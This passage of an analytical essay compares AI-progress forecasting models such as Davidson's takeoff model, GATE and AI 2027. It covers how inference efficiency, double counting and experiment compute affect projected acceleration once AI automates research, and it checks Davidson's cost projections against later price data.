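Despite the drop in numbers, 71,000 excellent researchers may achieve more than 900,000 mediocre ones. The company can also use both kinds of model, giving routine coding to those that take less compute to run and the hardest decisions to those that take more.

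Forecasters can handle the problem by including cost in the definition of a milestone. The AI Futures model's "automated coder" has an efficiency requirement, so a system that could do the work only at a prohibitive price wouldn't count. The forecaster must then predict how fast running costs fall.

### When AI does only part of the research

While people still do some of the tasks, the number of AI workers has a limited effect on output. Davidson uses a formula in which a shortage of any kind of work limits total output. If AI automates half the tasks, output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half. Under his best guess, it rises at most 8x, even with unlimited AI workers.

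The same formula gives the cases in between. With A AI workers for every person, output rises by a factor of

2 × (½A^(−½) + ½)^(−2)

Output is 2x with one AI worker per person, and rises to 3.9x with 5.2 per person or 4.5x with 9. Using 9 instead of 5.2 therefore overstates the workforce by 73% but output by only 16%. Davidson likewise finds that a lack of compute to run AI rarely delays automation in his simulations.

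In *GATE* the connection is weaker still. The growth rate of software, S, is θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is spending on software research in dollars, θ sets the overall productivity of research, and φ and λ govern its returns. Digital workers don't appear in this equation. They increase economic output, some of which pays for more research, so an error in the worker count affects software progress only through the economy.

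### Full automation and feedback

How a forecasting model treats inference efficiency matters most once AI does all the research. Davidson expects AGI to lead to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because the AIs doing the research would improve the software that runs them. He thinks it more likely than not that this progress would keep accelerating until total AI output had grown by several orders of magnitude, even without new chips.

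Whether it accelerates depends on two numbers. Let r be the doublings of software that result from one doubling of cumulative research. Davidson's estimate is 1.25, which he bases partly on a figure for past spending that he calls shaky. Let k be the doublings of research labour that result from one doubling of training efficiency when the chips stay the same. If cumulative research is X, labour is proportional to X^(rk), so

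growth rate of X ∝ X^(rk − 1)

Progress accelerates if rk is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − k) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month, Davidson's upper guess for the first doubling after AGI. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain.

| How software affects research labour | k | rk | Time for ten doublings |
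|---|---|---|---|
| More workers, only because models get smaller | 0.5 | 0.63 | 30 months |
| More workers, with running cost falling as fast as training cost (Davidson) | 1 | 1.25 | 5.8 months |
| Better and more workers, shared part counted once | 1.5 | 1.88 | 2.6 months |
| Better and more workers, both counted in full | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 months |

The last two rows assume that doubling training efficiency makes each worker twice as productive, which nobody has established, and that inference efficiency improves at the same rate as training efficiency. All the rows leave out limits on how efficient software can become. *GATE* includes such a limit, and growth slows as software approaches it.

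Double counting shortens the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, from 2.6 months to 1.8. Replacing Davidson's assumption with the pure square-root rule matters more, because progress then slows instead of accelerating, and the same gain takes two and a half years. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, the measured inference trend is faster than the square-root rule alone would predict, which favours Davidson's assumption. If training improves 6x a year and inference 3x, k is about 0.61 for workers of fixed ability and rk is about 0.77, so progress would slow in this case too unless the workers also became better.

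### Experiments as the bottleneck

AI researchers need compute to run experiments as well as to think. In AI 2027's forecast, the share of the leading company's compute that goes to experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The share for running AI researchers stays at 6% throughout 2027, because labour would already be abundant and adding more would leave too little compute for experiments. The number of AI researcher copies only doubles during 2027, but AI speeds up research 4-fold at the start of the year and 2,000-fold at the end, so nearly all of that increase has to come from better and faster researchers.

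Davidson's model also includes experiments as an input that AI labour can't fully replace, but it lets the share of compute for AI software researchers rise to about 20%. That is 3.3 times as much as a 6% share, so the difference changes the number of workers as much as a year of inference progress does.

Double counting could reverse a conclusion if experiment compute is a bottleneck. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, and experiment compute is fixed. A given increase in labour then has half the effect, so every k in the table halves. If both gains are counted in full, rk is 1.25 and progress accelerates, but if the shared part is counted only once, rk is 0.94 and progress gradually slows. Under Davidson's assumption that running cost falls as fast as training cost, rk is 0.63.

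Algorithmic progress may also ease this bottleneck. If training a test model to a given ability takes a third of the compute, researchers can run three times as many tests with the same compute. This would be a reason to track the two kinds of efficiency separately, since training efficiency would reduce the compute needed for experiments, while inference efficiency would mainly reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers. The saving on experiments disappears if researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the ones they plan to release.

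### Comparing an old forecast with later prices

*GATE*'s documentation lists comparisons of models' past performance as work the field does too little of. Davidson's report is old enough for a rough check. It projects that after investment picks up, software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years and operations per dollar initially double about every 3 years. Together, these gains cut the cost of running a worker of fixed ability by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

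For open-weight models on the price-performance frontier, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed score fell about 4.6x a year. Over the 19 months of their data, that is an 11-fold fall, compared with 2.4-fold at Davidson's rate. Both components of his rate look slow. Algorithmic progress lowered the price about 3x a year, compared with his 1.4x, and Epoch AI measured a 1.49x annual gain in performance per dollar across AI chips, compared with his 1.26x.

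The comparison is less clear for the typical open-weight model. Across all open-weight models, the price of a fixed score fell 1.2x a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.7x a year on the practice version of AIME, and Davidson's 1.7x lies between them. His rate is also for progress toward AGI, which he expected to be slower than progress on narrower tasks. He estimated that if software for AGI has improved faster than he assumed, AGI would arrive two to five years earlier than he forecast and the transition to full automation would be faster.
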